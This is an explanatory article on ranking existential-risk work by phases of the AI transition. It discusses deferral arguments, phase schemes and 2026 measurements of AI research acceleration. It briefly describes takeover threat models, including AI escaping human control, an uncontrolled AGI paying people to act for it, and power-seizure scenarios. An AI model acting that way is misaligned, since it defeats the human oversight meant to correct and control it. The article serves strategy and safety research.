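# Sorting existential-risk work by phase of AI development

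## What it means to sort work by phase

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and funders can't work on all of them at once, so they need a way to choose. A common method is to ask how much is at stake in each problem, how much difference extra effort would make, and how many people are already working on it. Some writers expect AI to change what people can do about every one of these problems, so they first ask whether a given piece of work has to happen before, during or after that change.

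The change they usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures these with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people, organized by a theory of mental abilities that grew out of a century of statistical work on test scores. The systems of 2025 were far ahead of people on some tasks but well behind on others, notably storing long-term memories. They did not pass, because the definition requires AI to match people across the full range of abilities tested. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, rates this one highly for precision but notes that it leaves open whether an AI passes if it can do each task when prompted.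 That matters to anyone who plans to hand work over to AGI, since a system that answers well when prompted may still be unable to run a research project by itself. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the term's lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to design good rules. It also makes it hard to tell whether AGI has arrived.

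Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people in every intellectual activity. He called the first such machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts.

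The AI transition is the whole period in which AI goes from today's systems to ones that do most of the world's cognitive work. Sorting by phase means taking this period and doing the following with it:

1. Divide the transition into phases. A phase begins or ends with a capability, an amount of AI labour or an institutional change, and not with a calendar date.
2. Assign each problem to a phase.
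3. Rank work by what the present phase requires.

Sorting by phase can produce a list that differs a good deal from a ranking by size. A very large problem may move down because people can deal with it better in a later phase, and a modest one may move up because only people in the present phase can address it.

One reason to use events instead of dates is that the timing is uncertain. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the evidence is too thin to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of possibilities. A ranking tied to events can still hold if the guess about the year is wrong, though it is more vulnerable to a wrong guess about the order of events.

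### A plain example

*Humanity's Last Prowess*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, shows the procedure with almost nothing added. Its author holds that the most important task in the world is now a smooth transition to AGI, and divides the technologies worth working on into three lists:

- **Pre-AGI survival:** climate (preventing extinction through climate change), defence (preventing a third world war) and longevity (keeping down the number of people who die before AGI arrives).
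- **Enabling AGI:** more compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI runs on; more energy; more robots and drones; AGI itself; and social and economic infrastructure that is ready for AGI.
- **Post-AGI survival:** neurotechnology (brain-computer interfaces, and brain emulation, which means reproducing the workings of a brain on a computer), AI safety (lowering the probability of a destructive AGI) and aerospace (a backup of humanity on Mars).

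The author also counts any technology and infrastructure these fields depend on, and adds that climate change is arguably secondary because it is so slow compared with the approach of AGI.

The post has had little or no visible influence. The mirror site GreaterWrong carries it with no author, date, votes or comments, and no later work appears to cite it. It shouldn't be read as the position of a school of thought. It is still useful to analyze because the whole scheme fits on a page, which makes it easy to see how the parts fit together.

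The lists rest on one premise, that AGI will be able to speed up all other technologies. The author concludes that work unrelated to AGI is "a waste of time at this point" and that every smart person should work on the transition to AGI instead. The argument repeats I. J. Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make, but it omits his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

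The conclusion needs more than the premise. It depends heavily on how soon AGI comes, since a vaccine that reaches children in five years saves lives for a decade if AGI is fifteen years off. Whether AGI will come before other large changes is also disputed. Nor does the premise explain which items are on the lists. Rockets, power stations, robots and brain interfaces are technologies too, and AGI could presumably speed them up as much as cancer research, so this reason for leaving cancer research until later applies equally to Mars. The lists must rest on some further criterion, which is never stated. Most likely, it is that certain things have to be in place when AGI arrives, or have to hold until then, and later help would be too late for them. The case for deferring (leaving a problem to a later phase because far more or better labour will be available then) depends on telling such things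 apart from the rest.

Longevity fits badly for a separate reason. Deaths from old age before AGI are not an existential risk, because they leave humanity's potential intact. Including it makes sense if one also wants people alive today to benefit from whatever medicine AGI brings. That is a respectable aim but a different one, and grouping both under pre-AGI survival does not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

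### The date of a danger and the date of the work

AI safety is the oddest entry, because the author files it under post-AGI survival but describes it as lowering the probability of a destructive AGI. People settle much of that probability while they are designing the system, training it and deciding whether to release it. Once a destructive AGI is running, safety work may do very little to lower it. The entry reasonably describes when the danger would strike, but it is wrong about when to do the work.

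Project planners keep these dates apart as a matter of routine. The latest safe start for a job is its deadline minus the time that the job takes, and the slack is whatever remains between now and that start:

slack = (date of danger − today) − duration of the work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one danger is ten years off and the defence against it takes nine years to prepare, while another danger is four years off and the defence takes one year. The distant danger leaves one year of slack and the near danger leaves three. Someone who goes by the date of danger alone may put off the distant one until the near one has passed, in year four, and the defence will then be ready three years too late. The slack shows that work on the distant danger has to begin within a year. (A single team could meet both deadlines, but only by doing the one-year job at once and going straight on to the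 nine-year one.)

The rest of the post-AGI list has the same trouble. The author gives no reason for including neurotechnology, but *We have to Upgrade*, another forum post, supplies one: work on brain-computer interfaces is itself a neglected way of working on AI safety. If the hope is that better-equipped people could keep up with AI, then the equipment has to exist, and people have to be using it, by the time AI pulls ahead. An implant that surgeons first fit some years after AGI would miss its purpose. A Mars settlement able to live without supplies from Earth would presumably also take a long time to build, however good the designs. (It is doubtful how far it would protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence, since a system able to overrun Earth could probably reach Mars as well. It makes more sense as insurance against a war or a pandemic, and in that case it need not sit under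 post-AGI survival at all.)

The post closes with a call for more attention to neurotechnology, AI safety and longevity in particular. Two of these three present priorities come from the post-AGI list, so the post does not treat the phases as the order in which to do the work. A reader who did would misunderstand its advice.

Keeping the dates apart does not by itself show that early work is better. In 2014 Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, looked at how the value of a year's work against existential risk changes with the year in which somebody does it. He found considerations on both sides:

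- *Nearsightedness* favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about its shape, and the more of today's effort will turn out to have been aimed at the wrong thing.
- *Course setting* favours starting early, because a small effort is easier to steer than a big one.
- *Self-improvement* does too. A researcher who acquires a skill now has the use of it in every later year.
- *Growth* works in a similar way: people who join a field early can bring in others, who bring in more.
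- *Serial depth* concerns work made up of steps that must follow one another. Extra people cannot compress such work at the end, so it has to begin in good time.

Ord advised putting more effort over the following decade into direction, skills and the size of the field. That decade has passed, and by his own reasoning the balance should have moved towards direct work on the dangers, at least for anyone who thinks AGI is near. Nearsightedness is now less of a concern, and growth has less time to produce benefits. The same general considerations favour different work depending on how far away the danger is, so a list of problems sorted by phase goes out of date even if every item was in the right place when its author wrote it.

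Uncertainty about when the danger will arrive complicates the arithmetic. If AGI might come in five years or in twenty-five, a six-year project started today would finish a year too late in the first case and nineteen years early in the second. Averaging the two dates would be misleading. The project may still be worth starting today in case AGI comes somewhere in between, and a shorter, cruder version may be worth having in case it comes soon. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that the community as a whole hold a portfolio of work, so that no one person has to bet on a single date.

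### Two meanings of enabling

*Humanity's Last Prowess* uses "enable" to mean bringing AGI about, and the first item on the middle list is more compute. Most writers on AI safety who speak of enabling work instead mean work that yields AI help people can trust, above all with safety research. This would include methods for checking whether an AI system's research is sound, and safeguards that let people use a system they do not fully trust without giving it the chance to do damage.

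The same project can be enabling in one sense and not in the other. A large new data centre brings AGI closer, and that alone would make it enabling work in the post's sense. A safety researcher would also want to know how much of the computing power will go to safety work, and whether anyone will be able to tell good AI-written safety research from bad by the time the data centre is running. If very little will go to safety and no one will be able to judge the research, the data centre works against enabling in the researcher's sense, because it shortens the time left to prepare. If the answers are better, it may count as enabling in both senses for a while. Someone who thinks governments should prohibit AGI altogether would want to restrict most of what is on the post's middle list.

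One entry could fit either meaning. "AGI-ready" social and economic infrastructure could mean institutions that let companies adopt AGI faster, or arrangements that help society absorb the shock, for instance by supporting people who lose their jobs. The post does not specify which.

It is also unclear why enabling AGI should rank high for someone worried about existential risk. One argument is that if AGI would help with war, climate and disease, each year without it prolongs our exposure to those dangers. But this works only if AGI is safer than the dangers it removes, which the post's own entry on destructive AGI puts in question. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build data centres and power supplies, whatever people concerned with extinction do. This may be why nothing from the enabling list appears among the fields that the post singles out for more attention.

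### Ord's three steps

Humanity's tasks can be sorted by phase without using AGI as the dividing line. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, Ord proposed a three-step strategy for humanity. The first step is to reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, in which humanity, no longer in immediate danger, works out what kind of future would be best. The third is to achieve humanity's potential.

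The steps come in this order because extinction, or a collapse with no recovery, would forfeit everything that comes later, whereas a delay in reaching the best future would lose comparatively little. Questions about the ideal society can therefore wait until humanity is safe from catastrophe. Within the first step, Ord distinguishes *preserving* humanity's potential, which means getting past the dangers of the next few decades, from *protecting* it, which means building safeguards that last. This is similar to the distinction between when a danger arises and when people work on it, since people can start now on institutions that will mainly affect risks several generations away.

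Ord's arithmetic shows why a low risk is not enough and has to keep falling. At a steady 1% per century, humanity could expect to last about 100 centuries, which is only 5% of the time it has already survived. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century. The chance of surviving every century is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

so humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however long the future is.

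In this scheme, AI is one of several dangers people must get past in the first step, and the second step begins once risk is low enough. But superintelligence could disrupt this order. If people wanted to give such systems large decisions before the world was secure, they would first have to settle some of the questions about values that Ord leaves to the long reflection, or find a way to keep those questions open.

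## How the boundaries between phases are drawn

Ord's first step ends once existential risk is low and will stay low. People would have to infer this from the state of their safeguards and many years without serious incidents. Some boundaries tied to AI are nearly as hard to observe, although they look more concrete. People can't use a ranking by phase to choose work until they decide which phase they are in.

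### Levels of capability

The most familiar kind of boundary is a level of ability. *Four Phases of AGI*, a forum post aimed at decision-makers without a technical background, stretches the term AGI to cover everything from chatbots to superintelligence and divides that range into four bands:

- Below-human systems can attempt many kinds of task but do worse than people on average. The author puts chatbots such as ChatGPT here and associates them with biased or false output, fraud and some help for people who want to build weapons.
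- Human-level systems can do a wide range of the valuable work that people do, though not necessarily all of it. The worries here are lost jobs, power collecting in a few hands, and AI that automates its own development.
- Moderately superhuman systems regularly do things that no known person could have done. People might lose control of them but would have a fighting chance.
- Superintelligent systems could beat the whole of humanity in a struggle for power, so the only protection is to avoid the struggle.

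The boundaries compare AI first with an ordinary worker, then with the cleverest people in history, and finally with all of humanity at once. Employers could tell whether AI does a wide range of valuable work, though with some delay, because firms take time to reorganize. Only specialists could judge whether a result was beyond any human. There is no safe way to test whether an AI could win a struggle against all of humanity, because it might not reveal that ability beforehand, and the struggle itself would reveal it too late.

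The author accepts that the bands are blurry and that people may not notice a transition at once. Abilities also advance at different rates, so one system can fall into two bands. The author suggests one possible timeline, with human-level systems from 2025 to 2028, moderately superhuman ones from 2028 to 2035 and superintelligence after that, if investment continues and nothing outside the field holds it back.

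### The amount of labour

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a memo from the Effective Altruism Forum, is written for AI strategy researchers, who study what governments, companies and others should do as AI advances. It defines an early period that ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for such research reaches 100 times today's level. It sets the multiple that high because so much labour would swamp most of what a researcher can add now, and it includes the extra month or two to give the new capacity time to produce something. The memo's "eyeballed guess" is that the period will end in five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15.

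A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings. If growth were steady, capacity would double about every nine months for the five-year figure, and every 2.7 or 27 months for the ends of the range. The guess therefore allows for very different rates of growth.

No one publishes a series for strategic research capacity. An analyst could count researchers and add the hours of work that AI does for them, but the hours count only if the work is good and people can recognize that it is. (The memo itself raises the danger of AI burying researchers in convincing-looking rubbish.) Steady exponential growth makes this less damaging than it sounds. If capacity doubles every *d* months, and an observer misjudges it by a factor of *k*, the observer will misdate the boundary by

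error in months = d × log₂(k)

so a fourfold mistake with a nine-month doubling time puts the date out by a year and a half. People could probably say afterwards roughly when they crossed this boundary, though a footnote in the memo concedes that there is no single moment of exit.

The events of the early period are harder to predict. If AI becomes good at strategic research later than at other things, the world may have changed a great deal before the period ends.

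### What companies believe they are building

A scheme from 2023 divides the field's history into an early game, a midgame and an endgame. The early game ended around 2022, when interest in AI became mainstream. In the midgame, companies build systems that they don't expect to transform the world, and alignment work (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is largely practice for later. The endgame begins when companies believe they are building models that will very soon be transformative and could take over. For planning, the scheme allowed four more years of midgame, a deliberately short guess, and then three years of endgame. Under the scheme, people should expect to apply existing alignment techniques during the endgame and not count on inventing fundamentally new ones.

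This boundary depends on a company's beliefs, so its managers and researchers can recognize when they cross it. Outsiders have to rely on what the company tells customers, regulators and investors, and it has reasons to tell each of them something slightly different. Companies may also disagree with one another or be wrong. But a company that wrongly thinks it is in the endgame will still behave as though it were, so anyone planning safety work there has to plan around that behaviour.

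### Hurdles still ahead

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Stages of Survival*, marks progress by what still stands between the world and an AGI that controls the future. He calls this a "fake framework", by which he means a simplification that he found useful. The stages that matter most for the present turn on base models, the large trained networks that companies build products from, and on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions:

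- (a) No existing base model could become an AGI without a new training run.
- (b) At least one could, with enough scaffolding, but nobody knows how to do it.
- (c) Somebody knows how.
- (d) AGI exists, and people control it.
- (e) AGI exists, and people control only some of it.

In the first of three later stages, humans have lost control of most AGIs but still control the future, which Mowshowitz doubts could last. By the third, AGI is spreading into space. Stages (b) to (e) each have three levels of access: one developer with tight restrictions, a few developers with some restrictions, or more or less anyone.

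The step from (a) to (b) can't be seen when it happens. A developer could train a model that is one clever piece of software away from AGI, and nobody would know until someone wrote the software. Mowshowitz points out that if everyone knew the world was in (b), it would be much easier to organize against moving to (c), but a great many people would also learn that the move was worth trying. The step from (d) to (e) may be hard to see too, since an uncontrolled AGI could pay people to act for it, and outsiders might struggle to prove who was directing whom.

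### The life of a system

All four schemes divide the history of the field, but another common scheme divides the life of a single AI system into training, deployment and diffusion. Misalignment belongs to training, misuse to deployment, and slower damage to institutions and livelihoods to diffusion, when the economy comes to depend on the system. A company may be training one model and selling another while the rest of the economy is still adapting to a third, so the world is always in all three stages. The scheme can therefore help a company decide who should check what, but it can't help a funder decide what to do this year and what to leave for later.

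The boundaries of the deployment phase should be the easiest to observe, because companies announce releases, but even these have become less clear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two variants of one underlying model on 9 November 2026. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), it offers the Mythos variant only to vetted organizations. Companies also use their newest models in their own research before anyone outside can use them, which is a kind of deployment.

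### Measurements from late 2026

The best-known yardstick is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

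Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds on half of attempts. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

By early 2026, models were exceeding the range that METR's task set could measure reliably. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. It also explains that the tasks are cleaner than real work,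 and that the human times are those of someone new to the project rather than an experienced member of staff.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newest measurements, which use much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from another news outlet, so they are third-hand. The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

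In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's November update, estimates that agents working alone succeed at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A one-in-three success rate on a single day's work seems inconsistent with handling tasks of "a few days" unless people step in along the way, which the definition allows. OpenAI researchers also credited people with most of the core ideas behind the company's latest models, according to a Russian news account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI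 уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

These numbers seem inconsistent with METR's. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or less, under a tenth of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research and that the gap is widening. He has a point about the overstatement, but it is less certain that the gap is widening, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate will understate the progress.

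Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with people still supervising. This too is self-reported, and the company's own models made the ratings. No newer value seems to be public, but METR has now done something close to an outside check on the wider question of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these conclusions at length, along with what staff told METR, which was that most of the gain comes from AI assisting people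 rather than working alone.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Ord has argued that the benchmark scores fit a speed-up of only 1.4 times, after allowing for a single jump from an unusually large training run. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

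The episode also suggests that a boundary can be hard to recognize while it is being crossed. Anthropic had set its own threshold, the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and had promised stronger security and monitoring by then. In August it reported that it was still below the threshold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's data, just under the threshold of 2. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's latest share-offering documents then acknowledged that it had crossed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up the development of its own successors.) If her account is right, Anthropic needed some months to determine which side of its own numerical threshold it was on, even with full access to its records, and outsiders judging vaguer boundaries will probably do worse.

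### Which phase is it now?

Capability depends on the kind of work. The systems of late 2026 look roughly human-level on well-specified computer tasks, below it on work that calls for judgment, and may be above it in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and that the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A newsletter is weak evidence for so large a claim, and a person shared in the work. If the claim holds up, the proof meets the author's test for "moderately superhuman" in one field, though the same generation of models can't design an evaluation that METR's staff would use.

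It is clearer that the labour boundary has not been crossed. For each researcher at OpenAI, agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, up from 0.5. Even if each of those agent-days were worth five human days, which is a generous assumption, a researcher with agents would do about 30 times (1 + 5 × 5.7) the work of one without, and that is in a field that suits AI far better than strategy does. METR has also tried to find the budget up to which spending on an AI agent produces more research progress than spending on a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports budgets between $0 and $3,300 for six models, based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Newer models would presumably do better, but strategic research capacity is almost certainly nowhere near 100 times what it was, so the early period continues.

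The evidence on company beliefs suggests that Anthropic, at least, is in the endgame. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities, and gave loss of control as one of his reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan while mentioning existential risk only briefly. The prospectus supports the "soon transformative" half of the definition better than the "could take over" half, though investors are the audience to whom a company would least want to stress the possibility of takeover. OpenAI is more guarded and asks readers not to take its reporting as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic is in the endgame, it got there about a year earlier than planned for in the 2023 scheme.

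Which of Mowshowitz's stages the world is in depends almost entirely on the definition of AGI. The world is already in (d) or beyond under the loose definition in *Four Phases of AGI*, but in (a) or (b) under a strict one. Nobody can say whether it is in (a) or (b), partly because scaffolding might make up for the poor long-term memory of the 2025 systems.

| Scheme | Phase in late 2026 | Work that moves up |
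|---|---|---|
| Capability (*Four Phases of AGI*) | Human-level, with parts above and below | Jobs, concentration of power, rules for superhuman systems |
| Labour (*Which questions can’t we punt?*) | Early period | Decisions that people must make within a few years |
| Company beliefs | Endgame at Anthropic, less clear elsewhere | Applying the safety techniques that exist |
| Hurdles (Mowshowitz) | (a) or (b) if AGI is strict, (d) or beyond if loose | Restricting access to models, or keeping control of them |

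The way phases are defined can affect whether a funder starts a five-year programme on new theory for aligning superintelligence. The capability scheme tentatively places superintelligence around 2035, so the programme would finish in late 2031 with time to spare. A funder who believes the endgame has begun would turn it down, because three years is not long enough. A funder using the labour scheme would put most of it off, since under that scheme questions about superintelligence can presumably wait unless there is a particular reason to take them up now.

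The two refusals rest on opposite grounds, one that the work is too late and the other that it is too early. They would lead to different priorities if AI stayed weak at judgment while companies built transformative systems anyway, which METR's results from November do not rule out. The help the labour scheme depends on would then arrive after the danger, so the scheme would have to rank the theory higher, while someone planning around a three-year endgame would not change their priorities.

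## The case for leaving problems to a later phase

The funder who uses the labour scheme puts off work on new theory for superintelligence because far more research labour should be available later. Nick Bostrom made a similar case in 2014, when no AI system could do much useful research. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", he argued that a superintelligence, or even people with moderately enhanced minds, would outdo today's thinkers on the fundamental questions of science and philosophy. Humanity could therefore leave some of those questions to its successors and spend the time making sure that those successors are competent.

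The argument depends on how to value a discovery. If somebody else would have made it later anyway, the discoverer's contribution is the use that people get from the answer in the meantime. Suppose the reported AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up. A mathematician who had found a proof in 2014 would have given the world the result about twelve years early. Those years may be worth a good deal to other mathematicians, but much less than ever having the result. By contrast, a discovery about how to control an AI system may be useless if it arrives after the system does.

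Bostrom wanted to put off pure philosophy and mathematics to make room for work on AI. More recent writers apply his reasoning to work on AI itself and would put off much of the research on superintelligence.

### Early papers on timing

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives nearsightedness as the reason for waiting, and this reason holds even if AI never helps with research. Ord thinks someone who starts too early relies needlessly on luck.

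The prospect of AI help also weakens some of his reasons for starting early. New recruits and new skills would matter mainly for what they add before that help is available. The argument for early course setting is weakened less, because it is well worth pointing a small effort in the right direction before it becomes enormous.

A year later, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Between two otherwise equally good pieces of work, he would choose the one that people can do sooner, and he would prioritise dangers that could arrive soon. He reasoned that if a danger strikes in five years, only today's small field will have worked on it, while if it strikes in forty, the field will have had decades to grow. Since each addition to a large total of work usually accomplishes less, a year of work aimed at the early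 case should achieve more if that case happens, but this has to be weighed against the probability that it won't.

Cotton-Barratt also argued that nearsightedness favours working on near dangers, because people can see more clearly what would help with them. But he acknowledged that someone worried about a late danger can recruit others and so bring about more work than one person could do alone.

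The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Ord's point about nearsightedness concerns when to work on a distant danger, while Cotton-Barratt's comparison mainly helps someone decide which danger to work on today. Someone who accepted both would work on near dangers now and on distant ones as they came closer.

### The argument in 2026

Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject with two co-authors in *Which questions can’t we punt?*, the memo behind the labour scheme. ("Punting" a question means putting it off.) His co-authors were Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Vaintrob posted the memo on 23 February 2026. The argument runs as follows:

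1. There are more open questions about AI strategy than researchers have time to answer.
2. At some point AI assistance, together with more attention from people, will give humanity far more capacity for this research.
3. A question that can wait until then will receive so much work that a contribution made now may be worth orders of magnitude less. A contribution escapes this discount if people use it before the extra capacity arrives, or if it makes the AI help come sooner or work better.
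4. Researchers should therefore give priority to informing the decisions that people must make before then.

Step 3 holds only if the extra capacity is available to work on a question before anyone needs the answer. The authors make this more plausible by assuming some continuity in AI progress, so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding big ones. People would then already have fairly advanced AI to advise them when they faced decisions about extremely advanced AI. They would also be closer to the problem and so less nearsighted about it, so Ord's reason applies too.

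The same reasoning will apply in later phases. Even deep into an intelligence explosion, waiting will bring more and better labour, so there will still be reason to put off whatever can wait. A question can no longer wait once a decision depends on it. To guard against misjudging which questions can wait, the authors recommend a low-effort first attempt at most of them.

They contrast their approach with three attitudes they think people in the field sometimes adopt. Some people believe the strategy is already clear and only needs implementing. Others think hard about the whole future and go wherever the largest stakes lead. Still others decide that everyone is so clueless that they may as well follow their curiosity. The authors see a place for each of these and want a good part of the field's effort, not all of it, to follow their approach.

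The argument might leave human strategists little to do except prepare to hand over their work, if it were taken further than its proponents take it. A commenter on the post wondered whether Forethought should be doing strategy at all, since so much of the plan was to leave research to future AI. In practice, doing the research and preparing to hand it over may differ little, because people who do the research learn what good work looks like and produce examples of it for AI systems to learn from.

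### What would stay on the list

The authors sort the questions that they would keep into five clusters:

- Understanding the early period. This covers which abilities AI will gain and how fast, whether the industry will shrink to a few developers, and which institutions will still matter. It also includes shocks from outside AI, such as an international conflict, and how the situation will affect the judgment of the people in charge.
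- Preparing for early challenges. Most arguments about AI seizing power concern superintelligence, so researchers need to find out how much of the danger exists before that. The same goes for coups that use AI, and for biological weapons. Societies will also have to work out which of their checks and balances will stop functioning when AI does much of the work, and repair them in advance.
- Looking ahead. Researchers can ask which conditions at the end of the early period would make later periods go well, and which early choices would be hard to reverse.
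- Exploring the early period's levers. People may be able to influence which effects of AI come first, by speeding up some applications and slowing down others. The authors think this could be one of the largest levers available. They also ask what to automate early, and how to get better tools for cooperation without making it easier for bad actors to collude.
- Clarifying foundations. What sort of thing is an AI system, and what is a system made up of several AIs and people? Which pressures decide the kinds of AI that companies build and release?

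The third cluster has a limit, which the authors call a foresight horizon. They would look no further than roughly the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold. They doubt that anyone can reliably picture the best distant future and work backwards to what people should do today, even if it is possible in principle. The reasoning has to pass through several periods that each offer a vast range of options.

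The fifth cluster is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, since questions about foundations are slow to answer and seldom affect a decision within a few years. The authors reply that better concepts would help with the other clusters, and that AI may learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones, in which case human work on concepts would keep its value longer than other human work. A commenter remained sceptical, arguing that this is probably the slowest research to do and the hardest to evaluate. Both could be right. Work that AI will be slow to take over is a good candidate for people to do now, but it is hard to know how much to spend on it if nobody can tell whether it succeeded.

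For questions about later stages, such as how to align a superintelligence or how to govern space, the authors argue that researchers should presume the work can wait unless they have an active reason to believe it is timely. Showing that the area is important and that few people have worked on it isn't enough. This departs from the common method of ranking problems, which counts the small number of people now in a field as a reason to join it. That number is misleading if a great deal of AI labour will enter the field before anyone needs its results.

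The presumption applies more to individual questions than to whole fields. In law, for instance, the authors would put off designing a legal system for people and superintelligent agents to share, but not working on rules for the weaker AI systems that come first. Investigating when an issue will arise is always reasonable, because the decision to defer depends on the answer.

### What a chance of later help is worth

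In a comment under the post, Ord agreed that the argument would hold if people could tell with certainty which topics would get more than 100 times as much work before anyone needed the results. He doubted that they could, and used a short calculation to show how much the uncertainty matters.

Let *p* be the probability that a topic receives *k* times as much work in time. If the help comes, work done now is worth about 1/*k* of what it would otherwise have been worth. If it doesn't, the work keeps its full value. The usual estimate of its value should therefore be multiplied by

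M = (1 − p) + p / k

In Ord's example, *p* is 50% and *k* is at least 100. If *k* is 100, M is about 0.51, so the prospect of help roughly halves the value of working on the topic now. The table gives M for other cases.

| Chance of help in time (p) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

M can never fall below 1 − *p*, however large *k* becomes. If AI has a 50% chance of helping in time, it makes little difference whether it would multiply research by a hundred or by a million. A forecast of how powerful AI will become is a poor guide to what can wait, unless it also covers whether the help will come in time and whether anyone will apply it to the topic.

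Halving the value of a topic often won't change what a person should do. Ord points out that the value of one person's work varies a great deal from topic to topic, and that it isn't rare for the best option in one category to be more than twice as good as the best in another. A lawyer with an unusual gift for space governance might well be in that position. At 90%, the late topic would have to be about nine times as good as the early one, which is much harder but still possible.

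The calculation assumes that help will be either overwhelming or absent, and Ord was unsure how best to relax this assumption. One natural way is to let *k* take several values and average 1/*k* over them. If a topic is equally likely to get 1, 10 or 100 times as much work, the average of 1/*k* is 0.37. Averaging the multiples first gives 37, and 1/37 is about 0.03, which makes the topic look less than a tenth as valuable as it is. Most of the value of working now comes from the case in which little help arrives, and averaging the multiples first gives that case too little weight.

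### Dividing the work

A field with many researchers has to decide how many to put on each topic. Ord assumes logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of the work on a topic brings the same gain. If *w* is the importance of the topic and *x* the total work that people will do on it without AI help, the value of the work is *w* × log(*x*), and one extra unit adds *w*/*x*. When *k* is large, that extra unit is worth almost nothing if the help arrives, so its expected value is roughly

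(1 − p) × w / x

The best division of labour is the one where an extra unit would be worth the same on every topic. Otherwise the field could gain by moving somebody. Setting the expression equal across topics gives

x proportional to w × (1 − p)

and so, for topics of equal importance, effort should be proportional to 1 − *p*. A topic with a 50% chance of overwhelming help should get half as much work as one that will get no help, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth.

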